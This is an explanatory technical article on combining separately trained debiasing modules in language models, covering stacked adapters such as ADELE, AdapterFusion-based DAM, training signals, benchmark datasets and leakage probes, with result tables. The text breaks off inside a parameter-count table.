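# Combining separately trained debiasing modules: stacked adapters, fusion layers and sparse weight differences

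## What modular debiasing tries to remove, and the tools it uses

Modular debiasing reduces social bias in a language model without permanently changing the model. Developers train a small component, called a debiasing module, for each protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as gender, age or race that the model's output should not depend on. They store these modules separately from the core model, so whoever runs the model can switch on none, one or several. Most of the founding experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used BERT, a text-reading model that Google released in 2018. Its common "Base" size has about 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so those experiments are more useful for understanding where the ideas came from than for predicting how present-day models behave. The main open question is whether separately trained modules still work when they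 run together.

### The case for an off switch

Search engines are the usual example. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, contrast two queries. A search engine should ignore gender when answering "how to become CEO", but it may need gender information to return useful results for "earliest pregnancy symptoms". *Grep-BiasIR* (2022) provides a test set of 118 queries of the first kind, which are neutral in wording but sensitive to bias, on topics such as child care and physical capabilities. Each query comes with relevant and irrelevant documents in neutral, male and female wordings, so a tester can check whether the engine ranks the male version of a page above an otherwise identical female one.

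Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022), in *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, give two more reasons for wanting a choice. Users may want different things, and debiasing sometimes reduces accuracy, which an operator may accept for one request but not another.

Conventional debiasing retrains the model's weights and produces a single, permanently altered model. An operator who wants every combination of attributes available therefore has to store a copy of the model for each one. With k attributes, each either removed or left alone, there are 2^k combinations, counting the original. Three attributes need eight copies of BERT-Base, or about 880 million parameters, and ten attributes need 1,024 copies. An operator who uses only two or three combinations needs only that many copies, so the argument for modular debiasing is strongest where the right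 combination varies from one request to the next.

More recent work gives this argument some support. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that recent debiasing methods that change a model's parameters significantly degrade the coherence of its text and its accuracy on tasks. They propose their own method to fix this, so the damage may be avoidable, but if it isn't, an operator who can switch debiasing off has less to lose. Debiasing by prompt would be simpler because it changes no weights, but *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompt-based strategy it tested consistently stopped a model's underlying bias from carrying over into its prompted answers.

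### Transformer layers, fine-tuning and adapters

BERT and nearly all later language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of similar layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) for every word or word piece and outputs an updated vector of the same length, d. Each layer has an attention sub-layer, which mixes information between words, and a feed-forward sub-layer, which transforms each word's vector separately. A skip connection adds each sub-layer's input back to its output, and a normalisation step then rescales the result. BERT-Base has 12 layers and d = 768. To classify a text, developers attach a small output network, the task head, to a vector from the last layer that represents the whole text. Most debiasing researchers look for bias in this vector, usually written z.

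Fine-tuning means continuing to train all of the model's weights on a new task, which produces a full new copy of the model each time. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, proposed the adapter as a cheaper alternative. They froze the original weights, inserted a small network after each of the two sub-layers, and trained the inserted networks. Leaving out constant terms, an adapter computes

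adapter(h) = h + U · g(D · h)

Here h is the sub-layer's output vector. The matrix D compresses it from d numbers to a much smaller number, m, g is a simple non-linear function, and the matrix U expands the result back to d numbers. The narrow middle gives the bottleneck adapter its name. Because the formula adds h back in, an adapter whose matrices start near zero passes its input through almost unchanged, so the modified network begins training as a near-copy of the original. Houlsby's team found that training can fail if the network starts too far from the original.

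One adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. With m = 64 in BERT-Base, that is 99,136, so two adapters in each of 12 layers have about 2.4 million parameters, or roughly 2% of the model. Three such sets of adapters plus one core model have about 117 million parameters, compared with 880 million for eight full copies of the model.

Houlsby and colleagues found that adapters performed almost as well as full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Using the larger version of BERT, adapters averaged 80.0 and full fine-tuning averaged 80.4, with each task's adapters adding 3.6% to the model's parameters. The experiments did not directly test whether adapters can remove information from a model. They also retrained the normalisation parameters for each task, so undoing such an adapter means restoring the old normalisation values as well as removing the adapter.

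A module can also be a change to the model's weights. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), distinguishes function composition, where a new step processes the output of an old one, from parameter composition, where the module is a set of numbers added to the existing weights. Adapters belong to function composition and add some computation to every run, whereas weight changes add no computation at run time once they have been added to the model. Two weight changes give the same model in whichever order they are added, but two adapters in series generally give different results depending on which comes first.

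### Two meanings of bias

Researchers in this field use "bias" for two different things, and a module that removes one may leave the other in place.

In one sense, bias is demographic information that can be recovered from a model's internal representation, z. Suppose a model reads a biography to predict the person's occupation, and z also makes it easy to work out the person's gender. The task head can then use gender in its prediction, even though gender isn't part of the task. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) showed experimentally that networks trained on text for other purposes encode demographic information in their intermediate representations. The corresponding goal, "fairness through blindness", is to make the attribute impossible to recover from z, so that the prediction cannot depend on it.

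The other meaning concerns the probabilities a model assigns to statements. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) gives an example from ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. When the pronoun was left blank in a sentence about someone who works in a famous hospital, ALBERT gave "she" a much higher probability if the person was a nurse, and "he" a higher probability if the person was a doctor.

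CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of 1,508 sentence pairs, turns this kind of preference into a number. The two sentences of a pair differ only in the words that identify a social group, and one of them expresses a stereotype more strongly. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, a software package of fairness tools, set out the calculation. The tester hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the hidden word. The sum of these is the sentence's score:

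score(S) = Σ log P(u | all other words of S), over the shared words u

The benchmark result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, so 50 means no overall preference. BERT's results in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* are 58.0 for gender, 58.1 for race and 71.4 for religion.

A model can have either kind of bias without the other. It has to encode the gender in "my wife is a surgeon" to handle a later "she" correctly, but it can do that without assigning a low probability to female surgeons. So when one module lowers a CrowS-Pairs score and another makes gender harder to read from z, the two results can't sensibly be ranked against each other, because they measure different biases.

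### Training signals

A module needs something to push its parameters in the right direction. Three methods recur in this literature.

Gradient reversal comes from Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They wanted image classifiers trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another kind, and their solution was to make the two kinds indistinguishable in the network's internal features. Debiasing borrows the method and puts the protected attribute in place of the picture's source. With biographies, occupations and gender, one training step runs as follows:

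1. The model, with the debiasing module switched on, turns a biography into the vector z.
2. The task head predicts the occupation from z. A second classifier, the adversary, predicts the gender from the same z. Each prediction has a loss, a number that grows with the error: L_task and L_adv.
3. The adversary's own weights move so as to reduce L_adv, which makes it better at reading gender.
4. The training signal (the gradient) then travels back from the adversary towards the module. On the way it passes through a gradient reversal layer, which leaves z unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The module's weights therefore move in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

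For the module's weights δ and a step size μ, the update is

δ ← δ − μ (∂L_task/∂δ − λ · ∂L_adv/∂δ)

Without the minus sign before λ, training would make gender easier to read from the features. The size of λ sets how much removing gender information counts relative to the task. Ganin and Lempitsky applied this update to every weight that produces the features, whereas a modular scheme applies it only to the module's weights.

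The weakness of adversarial training is that a module may learn to defeat one classifier while leaving the information in a form that another classifier could detect. Hauzenberger and colleagues train against five adversaries with different starting weights and average their losses, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Maximum mean discrepancy does without an adversary. The training data fall into two groups, A and B, according to the protected attribute, and the loss measures how far apart the groups' representations lie:

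L = ‖ average of φ(z) over group A − average of φ(z) over group B ‖²

The function φ maps each vector into a richer space before the averaging, because groups with the same average can still differ. If z is a single number, for example, half of the women's biographies might sit at −1 and half at +1, while all of the men's sit at 0. Both averages are 0, so comparing them finds no difference, even though z separates the groups perfectly. A suitable φ makes the loss respond to the whole shape of each group's distribution. In practice, φ doesn't have to be computed, because expanding the square leaves only average similarities between pairs of texts (those within A, plus those within B, minus twice those across the groups), and a similarity function known as a kernel supplies them.

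*Deep Domain Confusion* (2014) used this quantity as a training loss for image classifiers. Hauzenberger and colleagues brought it into modular debiasing with a mixture of Gaussian kernels, under the heading "mutual information reduction". The loss compares two groups at a time, so for attributes with more than two values they compare each group with all the rest.

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training text but not the loss. The method goes back to *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). A developer takes a list of word pairs such as he/she and father/mother, finds sentences that contain one member of a pair, and swaps in the other. The two-sided version trains on both the original sentence and the altered copy, while the one-sided version keeps only the copy. In the two-sided set, "he is a nurse" appears as often as "she is a nurse", which weakens the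 statistical link between the pronoun and the job.

The quality of the result depends on the word list. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that such lists can be expensive to collect and that the method essentially doubles the training data. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, add that swapping words by dictionary can produce ungrammatical sentences and has no effect on words outside the list. For example, a demonstration list in *FairLangProc* pairs "his" with "hers", so a literal swap turns "his coat" into "hers coat". The list also pairs "priest" with "nun", which changes more than gender.

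The choice of signal partly determines which kind of bias a module addresses. Gradient reversal and maximum mean discrepancy act directly on z, and they need a label for the protected attribute on every training text. Augmentation needs no such labels, but it works only where the attribute appears in the text as a replaceable word. It is of little use when the attribute belongs to the author, such as the age of someone writing a tweet, because there is no word to swap.

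### The shared datasets

Three datasets turn up again and again in experiments on attribute removal.

| Dataset | Texts | Task | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | about 430,000 online biographies | predict which of 28 occupations the person has | gender (two groups) |
| FDCL18 | about 62,000 tweets | label the tweet normal, spam, abusive or hateful | race, inferred from dialect (two groups) |
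| PAN16 | about 200,000 tweets | predict whether the tweet mentions another user | the author's gender (two groups) and age (five groups) |

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues introduced the BIOS dataset in *Bias in Bios* (2019). Its size varies slightly between versions; *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) used 397,340 biographies. In the debiasing experiments, the model sees each biography without the name, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. De-Arteaga's team found that removing these does not eliminate gender bias, because other words still indicate gender. They compared true positive rates, meaning the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it correctly, and found that the gaps between women and men followed the existing gender imbalance of the occupations. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) gives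 the example of surgeons, whom a classifier recognises more reliably from "he" biographies than from "she" biographies.

The race labels in FDCL18 need more caution because they were inferred from dialect, not reported by the people who wrote the tweets. A separate language model, TwitterAAE, used each tweet's wording to estimate how likely its dialect was to be African American or White American, and the researchers kept the label if the estimate was above 0.5. Removing "race" from a model trained on this dataset therefore means removing whatever wording patterns TwitterAAE used to make its estimates. The task classes are also imbalanced, with about 73% of the tweets labeled normal and only 4% hateful.

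PAN16 is the most important of the three datasets for combining modules, since it is the only one with two protected attributes per text. The largest of its five age groups (18–24, 25–34, 35–49, 50–64, and 65 and over) holds 40% of the tweets, and the smallest holds 1%. BIOS and PAN16 both label gender only as female or male, a limitation that Kumar and colleagues and Hauzenberger and colleagues both acknowledge.

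### Probes and leakage

To test whether a module has removed an attribute, researchers train a probe, a new classifier that predicts the attribute from z. Some papers call it an attacker. The adversary in gradient reversal makes the same prediction, but the probe is not used to train the module. Researchers keep the probe separate because *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* concluded that the adversary's score during training cannot be trusted and must be checked with a separately trained attacker.

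Both the Kumar and the Hauzenberger experiments freeze the model with its modules in place, train five small two-layer networks as probes on z, and report the most successful one. Reporting the best probe makes the test stricter, because one probe that happens to train badly cannot make a module look effective.

Leakage is the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on each group. Plain accuracy would mislead on uneven data. On PAN16, a probe that always predicted the largest age group would be right 40% of the time without using z. Its balanced accuracy would be (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 20%, which is chance for five groups. For two groups, chance is 50%. Complete removal would bring leakage down to chance, but a low score only shows that these particular probes failed to predict the group.

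Before any debiasing, leakage varies widely between datasets. For BERT-Base after ordinary fine-tuning, Hauzenberger and colleagues measured 67.2% for gender on BIOS, 93.0% for dialect on FDCL18, and 70.4% for gender and 53.6% for age on PAN16. The modest BIOS figure is expected, since names and pronouns had already been removed from the biographies. Kumar and colleagues got similar values for the same model in most cases, but for age on PAN16 they measured 42.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points over three runs. This 11-point gap arose without any debiasing, between two papers from largely the same research group, so leakage figures are best compared only within one paper.

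### Three questions for every scheme

The schemes differ in architecture and often in what they measure, so a single ranking would not mean much. Three practical questions still apply to all of them:

- What does the operator store for each protected attribute?
- What has to be retrained when someone adds an attribute?
- Does switching everything off restore the original model?

The baseline is to store a full debiased copy of the model for each combination of attributes. Each new attribute doubles the number of combinations to train, and the original model is lost unless someone kept it. Modules are so small that a modular scheme should almost automatically use less storage.

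Debiasing schemes that look alike can differ in how much retraining they need when an attribute is added. If every module works independently, only the new attribute's module has to be trained. If a further component learns how to blend the modules' outputs, it has been trained only on the old set and probably needs retraining each time the set changes.

If training left the core weights unchanged, removing a debiasing module restores the core model exactly, but not necessarily the whole system. A task head trained with the module active has learned to use debiased vectors, so without the module it receives a kind of input it was never trained on.

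## Stacking: a task adapter on top of a debiasing adapter

The simplest way to run two adapters together is in series. In each transformer layer the debiasing adapter processes the output first, and the task adapter processes the result:

h → A_bias(h) → A_task(A_bias(h))

Stacking comes from work on multilingual models. *MAD-X* (2020), a framework for transferring a task from one language to another, places a task adapter on top of a language adapter, and the user swaps the language adapter when the language changes. For debiasing, a debiasing adapter replaces the language adapter beneath the task adapter.

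A toy case shows why the order matters. Suppose a layer's output is only two numbers, (x, y), and each adapter has a bottleneck of one number, with g(a) = max(0, a):

A_bias(x, y) = (x − max(0, x − y), y)

A_task(x, y) = (x, y + max(0, x))

The debiasing adapter lowers the first number to match the second whenever the first is larger. With the input (3, 1), the two orders give:

- debiasing adapter first: (3, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 2)
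- task adapter first: (3, 1) → (3, 4) → (3, 4)

In the second order, the task adapter has already raised the second number above the first, so the debiasing adapter has nothing to correct and has no effect.

### ADELE

Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021) introduced debiasing adapters, which they called ADELE, in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*. They put an adapter with a 48-dimensional bottleneck after the feed-forward sub-layer in each of BERT-Base's 12 layers. This adds 884,736 parameters, about 0.8% of the model.

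With BERT frozen, they trained the adapters to predict hidden words, which is how BERT learned. The training text was a third of a corpus of English Wikipedia and books, plus a gender-swapped copy made with 193 word pairs. It came to about 105 million sentences and included no task data.

They then measured gender bias with three intrinsic tests, which examine the language model itself (WEAT, BEC-Pro and DisCo), and two extrinsic tests, which examine its behaviour after training on a task (Bias-STS-B and Bias-NLI).

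| Test | What it measures | Unbiased value | BERT | BERT with ADELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | whether male words lie closer to science words, and female words to art words | 0 | 0.79 | −0.98 |
| BEC-Pro | how much more strongly professions go with male terms than with female terms | 0 | 1.33 | 0.39 |
| DisCo | overlap between the words predicted for a man's name and for a woman's | 1 | 0.811 | 0.886 |
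| Bias-STS-B | change in a sentence-similarity score when "man" becomes "woman" | 0 | 0.313 | 0.121 |
| Bias-NLI | share of unwarranted inferences that the model correctly labels "neutral" | 1 | 0.010 | 0.127 |

Task performance hardly changed. The correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 88.78 to 88.93, and accuracy on MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.77% to 84.13%.

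Two of the bias results are weaker than they look. On WEAT, BERT's original bias was not statistically significant, and the adapter produced a larger score in the opposite direction. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (2022) found a similar effect in a debiasing adapter. Words without context became more similar to female pronouns than to male ones, but the gender information disappeared once the words had context. WEAT also uses single words as input, so the overcorrection may matter less in full sentences. In a typical Bias-NLI item, the model must decide whether "a woman bought a car" implies "a physician bought a car", contradicts it, or does neither. Even with ADELE, the model wrongly chose implication or contradiction for 87% of the items.

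Lauscher and colleagues also trained an adapter inside multilingual BERT on English text and tested it in German, Spanish, Italian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish. Average bias on BEC-Pro fell from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in a German version. WEAT results were mixed across the six languages. With word vectors averaged over all layers, the Italian score went from 1.02 to −0.25, the Russian score fell only from 1.49 to 1.24, and the Spanish score barely changed.

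### Keeping the debiasing through task training

For the two extrinsic results above, Lauscher and colleagues trained the whole model further on the task, including BERT's own weights and the debiasing adapter. Removing the adapter therefore no longer restores the original BERT. The further training also weakens the debiasing, an effect they call "fairness forgetting". After 10,000 MNLI training examples, the model with ADELE was still much fairer than plain BERT, but by 25,000 most of the advantage had gone.

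Their remedy was to freeze both BERT and the debiasing adapter, stack a task adapter on top, and train only the task adapter and the output classifier on MNLI.

*PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) trained a debiasing adapter on gender-swapped biographies rather than general text, then froze the adapter and trained BERT's weights on the task.

| Experiment | BERT's weights | Debiasing adapter | Bias-NLI, share neutral | MNLI accuracy |
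|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauscher and colleagues | trained | none | 0.010 | 84.77% |
| Lauscher and colleagues | trained | trained further | 0.127 | 84.13% |
| Lauscher and colleagues (stack) | frozen | frozen | 0.557 | 81.30% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | trained | none | 0.02 | 80.52% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | trained | frozen | 0.02 | 80.11% |

Agarwal's result suggests that freezing the debiasing adapter does little good if the core model's weights can still change. The stack did far better, but its accuracy was about three points lower.

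It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from the debiasing adapter, because Lauscher and colleagues did not report results for a task adapter on frozen BERT without a debiasing adapter beneath it. Training fewer weights may reduce bias by itself. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) trained an ordinary BERT on WinoBias, a dataset about which person a pronoun refers to. On the harder examples, full fine-tuning left a gap of 2.91 points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases, while training only an adapter left a gap of 0.51. GPT-2 showed no such benefit, and each figure comes from a single run. In addition, "neutral" is the right answer to every Bias-NLI item, so anything that makes a model choose "neutral" more often raises its score. The stack's 81.30% on MNLI rules out a model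 that always answers "neutral", but not one that chooses it somewhat too often.

### Which adapter should go first?

In *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation*, Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto (2022) trained one adapter on online debates and another on text with swapped identity words (such as "Muslim" and "Christian"), each directly on the frozen model. To test the effect of order, they stacked the two both ways and compared how readily the model predicted stereotyped sentences and the same sentences about the other group.

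For anti-Muslim bias in BERT, stacking with the debiasing adapter at the bottom brought the difference below statistical significance in three of four set-ups, compared with one of four when the argumentation adapter was at the bottom. Debiasing first also worked better in GPT-2, where Holtermann and colleagues tested bias against queer people. They suggest that each adapter has learned to expect input straight from the transformer, so the debiasing adapter works better when it gets that input. This resembles the toy example on a larger scale, but four set-ups and a significance threshold are weak evidence.

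Placing the debiasing adapter at the bottom of the stack protects it only partly. The stack repeats in every layer, so from the second layer onwards the debiasing adapter receives vectors that a task adapter has already changed, and its effect can change even though its weights are frozen.

Holtermann and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the ADELE study, though only for task quality. They trained a task adapter to rate arguments, with and without a frozen debiasing adapter below it. In BERT, the debiasing adapter changed the correlation with human ratings by −0.010 to +0.014 across four test sets. In GPT-2, the changes were similarly small on three sets, but the correlation fell from 0.658 to 0.620 on the fourth, which contained community questions and answers.

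### The dependence objection

Kumar and colleagues object that the upper adapters in a stack depend on the lower ones and cannot be learned on their own. If so, stacking is poorly suited to turning debiasing for individual attributes on and off.

If an operator removes the debiasing adapter, the task adapter receives h instead of the A_bias(h) = h + U · g(D · h) it received in training. In the first layer the difference is the debiasing adapter's correction, U · g(D · h), and later layers can enlarge or shrink it. If the operator instead adds a second debiasing adapter, say one for age after one for gender, the task adapter receives A_age(A_gender(h)), which includes a correction that was absent during its training. The age adapter's input also differs from its training input, because it was trained on the transformer's output, not the gender adapter's. The operator also has to choose an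 order, and three debiasing adapters can be stacked in six different orders.

In *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, Kunz and Holmström (2024) measured the damage from removing a lower adapter, which the debiasing studies above did not do. They used language adapters with multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a similar multilingual model. In their cleanest test, they trained a task adapter on top of an English adapter, removed the English adapter, and tested in English, so that nothing else changed.

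| Model and task (English) | English adapter kept | English adapter removed | Task adapter trained without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, spotting paraphrases | 91.4% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| XLM-R, inference | 81.8% | 81.5% | 81.7% |
| Multilingual BERT, spotting paraphrases | 91.3% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Multilingual BERT, inference | 78.1% | 70.9% | 77.7% |

So the objection barely matters in one model but matters a lot in the other. The last column shows that multilingual BERT can do both tasks well without a language adapter, so most of its loss comes from the mismatch between the task adapter and its new input. Debiasing adapters may cause less trouble because they are smaller. In a related study, *Cross-Lingual Transfer with Target Language-Ready Task Adapters* (Parović, Ansell and colleagues, 2023), the language adapters had bottlenecks half as wide as the model. That is 384 dimensions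 in a BERT-Base-size model, compared with 48 in ADELE.

Parović and colleagues also offer a remedy, switching between several lower adapters while the task adapter trains. On finding names in text in nine African languages, this raised the average score from 67.96 to 69.86. Leaving the target language's adapter out of the rotation still gave 69.43, so the task adapter seems to have become more tolerant of unfamiliar adapters. A debiasing version would rotate through "none", "gender", "age" and "both" during task training. This is an obvious experiment, but no one appears to have published it.

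The best reply to Kumar and colleagues is that the debiasing adapter doesn't depend on the task adapter in training, even though the task adapter depends on it. Developers train the debiasing adapter on general text before anyone has chosen a task, so they can train it once, share it and put it under many task adapters. Lauscher and colleagues used the same kind of adapter for sentence similarity and for inference. This answers the claim about separate training for the debiasing adapter. It doesn't show that the debiasing works equally well under every task adapter, and it doesn't help an operator who wants to change the lower adapters while keeping the same task adapter.

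### Adapters, prefixes and prompts compared

A stack can only be as good as the debiasing modules in it. In their main experiment, Xie and Lukasiewicz compared adapters with prefix tuning, which adds trained vectors to the attention sub-layer of every layer, and prompt tuning, which adds them only in front of the input text. They trained each of these small modules on Wikipedia text with swapped identity words, keeping the core model frozen, and tested it alone. The table gives CrowS-Pairs scores, where 50 means no overall preference for stereotypes.

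| Model and bias | Original | Full fine-tuning | Prefix | Prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 57.3 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| GPT-2, gender | 56.9 | 55.9 | 54.7 | 54.1 | 52.3 |
| BERT, race | 62.3 | 57.7 | 57.4 | 58.3 | 57.2 |
| GPT-2, race | 59.7 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| BERT, religion | 62.9 | 65.3 | 72.8 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-2, religion | 62.9 | 54.9 | 61.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |

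For gender, adapters with only about 304,000 parameters performed best in both models. They also did less harm to GPT-2's language ability than full fine-tuning. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 29.7 to 35.3 with the adapter and to 81.8 with full fine-tuning. *GRADIEND* (2025) likewise found little benefit from swapped text without adapters. GPT-2's gender score on StereoSet, another stereotype benchmark, moved only from 62.6 to 61.5, within the margin of error.

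Debiasing worked less well for race and religion than for gender, even though Xie and Lukasiewicz allowed much larger modules. The religion adapters had a bottleneck of 384 dimensions, or about 7 million parameters. In BERT, all three kinds of module made the religion score worse, but that test has only 105 sentence pairs, so each pair moves the score by almost a point. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the weaker results to the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more ambiguous words. A stack of gender, race and religion adapters trained this way would therefore contain one good module and two doubtful ones, even before any interference between them.

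### Larger models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to stack debiasing adapters in a larger model. A survey, *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), mentions stacking a general debiasing adapter with a domain-specific one in LLaMA models, but cites no results for it. Researchers who train one adapter per kind of bias have mostly used fusion layers instead, as in *MAFIA* (2024) and *Open-DeBias* (2025).

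In larger models the usual small module is LoRA, a compact change to the weights. *PRIDE* (2025), which tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, noted that the use of LoRA against identity bias "remains sparse". The recent method most similar to ADELE is by Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*. They trained one LoRA module against gender bias in each of three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The module is switched on only when an input is similar enough to one of 3,953 stored stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs scores fell from 59.1 to 55.6 in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and from 57.5 to 56.3 in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The method automates switching the debiasing module off, but it uses one module per model and no task adapter, so the results don't show how modules combine.

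### What stacking costs an operator

The operator stores one debiasing adapter per protected attribute and at least one task adapter per task. Training a separate task adapter for every combination of k attributes takes 2^k task adapters per task. At ADELE's size, three attributes would need three debiasing adapters and eight task adapters for a single task. Together they have about 9.7 million parameters, far fewer than eight copies of BERT, and training the task adapters is a bigger burden than storing them.

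Adding an attribute may require retraining the task adapter, depending on how well the adapter still works when its input changes. The multilingual results suggest that this varies a lot from model to model.

Switching off all the added modules restores the core model, but to recover the original task system, the operator also needs a task adapter and task head trained without a debiasing adapter underneath.

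## Fusion layers trained to keep task accuracy and remove attributes

Adapters can also run side by side on the same input, so none of them depends on another's output and there is no order to choose. The next transformer layer takes a single vector, so a fusion layer combines the adapters' outputs in a weighted sum whose weights depend on the text.

### How AdapterFusion blends adapters

Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020) designed the fusion layer in *AdapterFusion* to let one task benefit from adapters trained on others. Training a model on several tasks in sequence tends to destroy what it learned first, and training on all of them at once requires having all the data together and a way to balance the tasks. *AdapterFusion* instead trains one adapter per task on a frozen model, then freezes the adapters too and trains only the layer that combines them.

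The blending happens in every transformer layer, separately for each word. Let h be the output of the feed-forward sub-layer and v₁, …, vₙ the outputs of the n adapters that received it. Then

scoreᵢ = (Q · h) · (K · vᵢ)

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / (exp(score₁) + … + exp(scoreₙ))

output = weight₁ · V · v₁ + … + weightₙ · V · vₙ

The trained parts are the query matrix Q, the key matrix K and the value matrix V. Each matrix is d × d, and all the adapters share the same three. The second line is the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With three adapters and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

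At the start of training, V has ones on its diagonal and tiny random numbers elsewhere, so it passes the adapters' outputs through almost unchanged. Pfeiffer's team also penalised large values in V to keep the fusion layer from adding much capacity of its own.

Across 16 language-understanding tasks, BERT-Base averaged 76.05% accuracy with one adapter per task and 77.33% with a fusion layer that combined all 16 adapters. Most of the gain came from tasks with little training data. On RTE, a small inference dataset, accuracy rose from 71.04% to 76.82%, while on the much larger MNLI it stayed at about 84.3%. Where the other adapters did not help, the fusion layer mostly weighted the task's own adapter.

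That last result is useful for transfer between tasks but a problem for debiasing. An adapter that hides gender rarely helps a model predict occupations, so training a fusion layer only for accuracy does little to encourage its use. The first debiasing method built on AdapterFusion added the debiasing goals to the fusion layer's training, though some later systems still train on the task loss alone.

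### The three stages of DAM

Kumar and colleagues call their method DAM, short for "Debiasing with Adapter Modules". BERT's weights stay frozen throughout, and training has three stages:

1. Train a task adapter and its task head on the task loss alone.
2. For each protected attribute, train a debiasing adapter on the reversed loss of an adversary, without any task loss.
3. Freeze all the adapters and train the fusion layer on the task loss and all the debiasing losses together.

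The third stage applies the gradient-reversal update to the fusion layer's weights, with one adversarial term for each protected attribute. Kumar's team set every λ to 1 rather than tuning the balance between accuracy and debiasing. They also repeated training examples in BIOS and FDCL18 until both groups were equally common within each occupation or tweet category.

The second stage makes the debiasing adapters independent of one another and of the task adapter, which stacking could not do. But their loss would not penalize an adapter that hid gender perfectly by turning every biography into the same vector. The fusion layer therefore has to find a mixture that is still useful for the task.

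Training a debiasing adapter independently of the task loss does not guarantee that it will work on other data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers could share debiasing adapters as stand-alone products, but they tested each adapter only on the dataset it was trained on. They also warn that adversarial debiasing may generalise poorly to text from other domains.

### Results with one protected attribute

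The main experiments compare DAM with four simpler set-ups. Each BERT-Base result here is an average over three runs. Chance level for leakage is 50%.

| Set-up | BIOS accuracy | BIOS gender leakage | FDCL18 accuracy | FDCL18 race leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 67.2% | 84.8% | 95.9% |
| Full fine-tuning with debiasing | 84.2% | 58.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| Task adapter alone | 84.8% | 67.8% | 82.3% | 95.9% |
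| One adapter trained on both goals | 84.4% | 60.9% | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| DAM | 84.9% | 58.9% | 84.8% | 73.5% |

DAM matches debiased fine-tuning, which changes all of BERT's weights. Their leakage differs by about half a point, less than the variation of about a point between runs of debiased fine-tuning. Compared with a single adapter trained on both goals, DAM's leakage is 2.0 points lower on BIOS and 4.4 points lower on FDCL18. In BERT-Mini, which has about 11 million parameters, the gaps are 5.2 and 4.4 points. Even so, DAM removes only about half of the leakage above chance on each dataset.

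Kumar and colleagues also tried iterative null-space projection, which needs no adversary. It repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the direction in z that the classifier used. On BIOS this reduced leakage to 50.5%, almost exactly chance, but accuracy fell to 66.3%. DAM's result is therefore a compromise between removing gender and preserving task accuracy, and z still contains some gender information.

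On FDCL18, DAM is 2.5 points more accurate than the task adapter alone, even though it uses the same task adapter and is also trained to remove attributes, which should make the task harder. The gain probably comes from the third stage, which trains the system on the task again with many new weights. The result therefore does not show that debiasing itself leaves accuracy intact. A fairer baseline would be a fusion layer trained only on the task loss, which Kumar's team did not report. On this dataset, an operator who switched debiasing off would get a less accurate classifier.

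### What the parameter counts contain

Kumar and colleagues list about 24.8 million trainable parameters for DAM in BERT-Base, compared with 110 million for full fine-tuning. The published total matches the following breakdown exactly:

| Part trained in the third stage | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Fusion layers: 12 × (3 × 768² + 2 × 768) | 21,252,096 |
| Task head for four classes | 593,668 |
| Adversaries, needed only during training | 2,960,650 |
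| Total | 24,806,414 |

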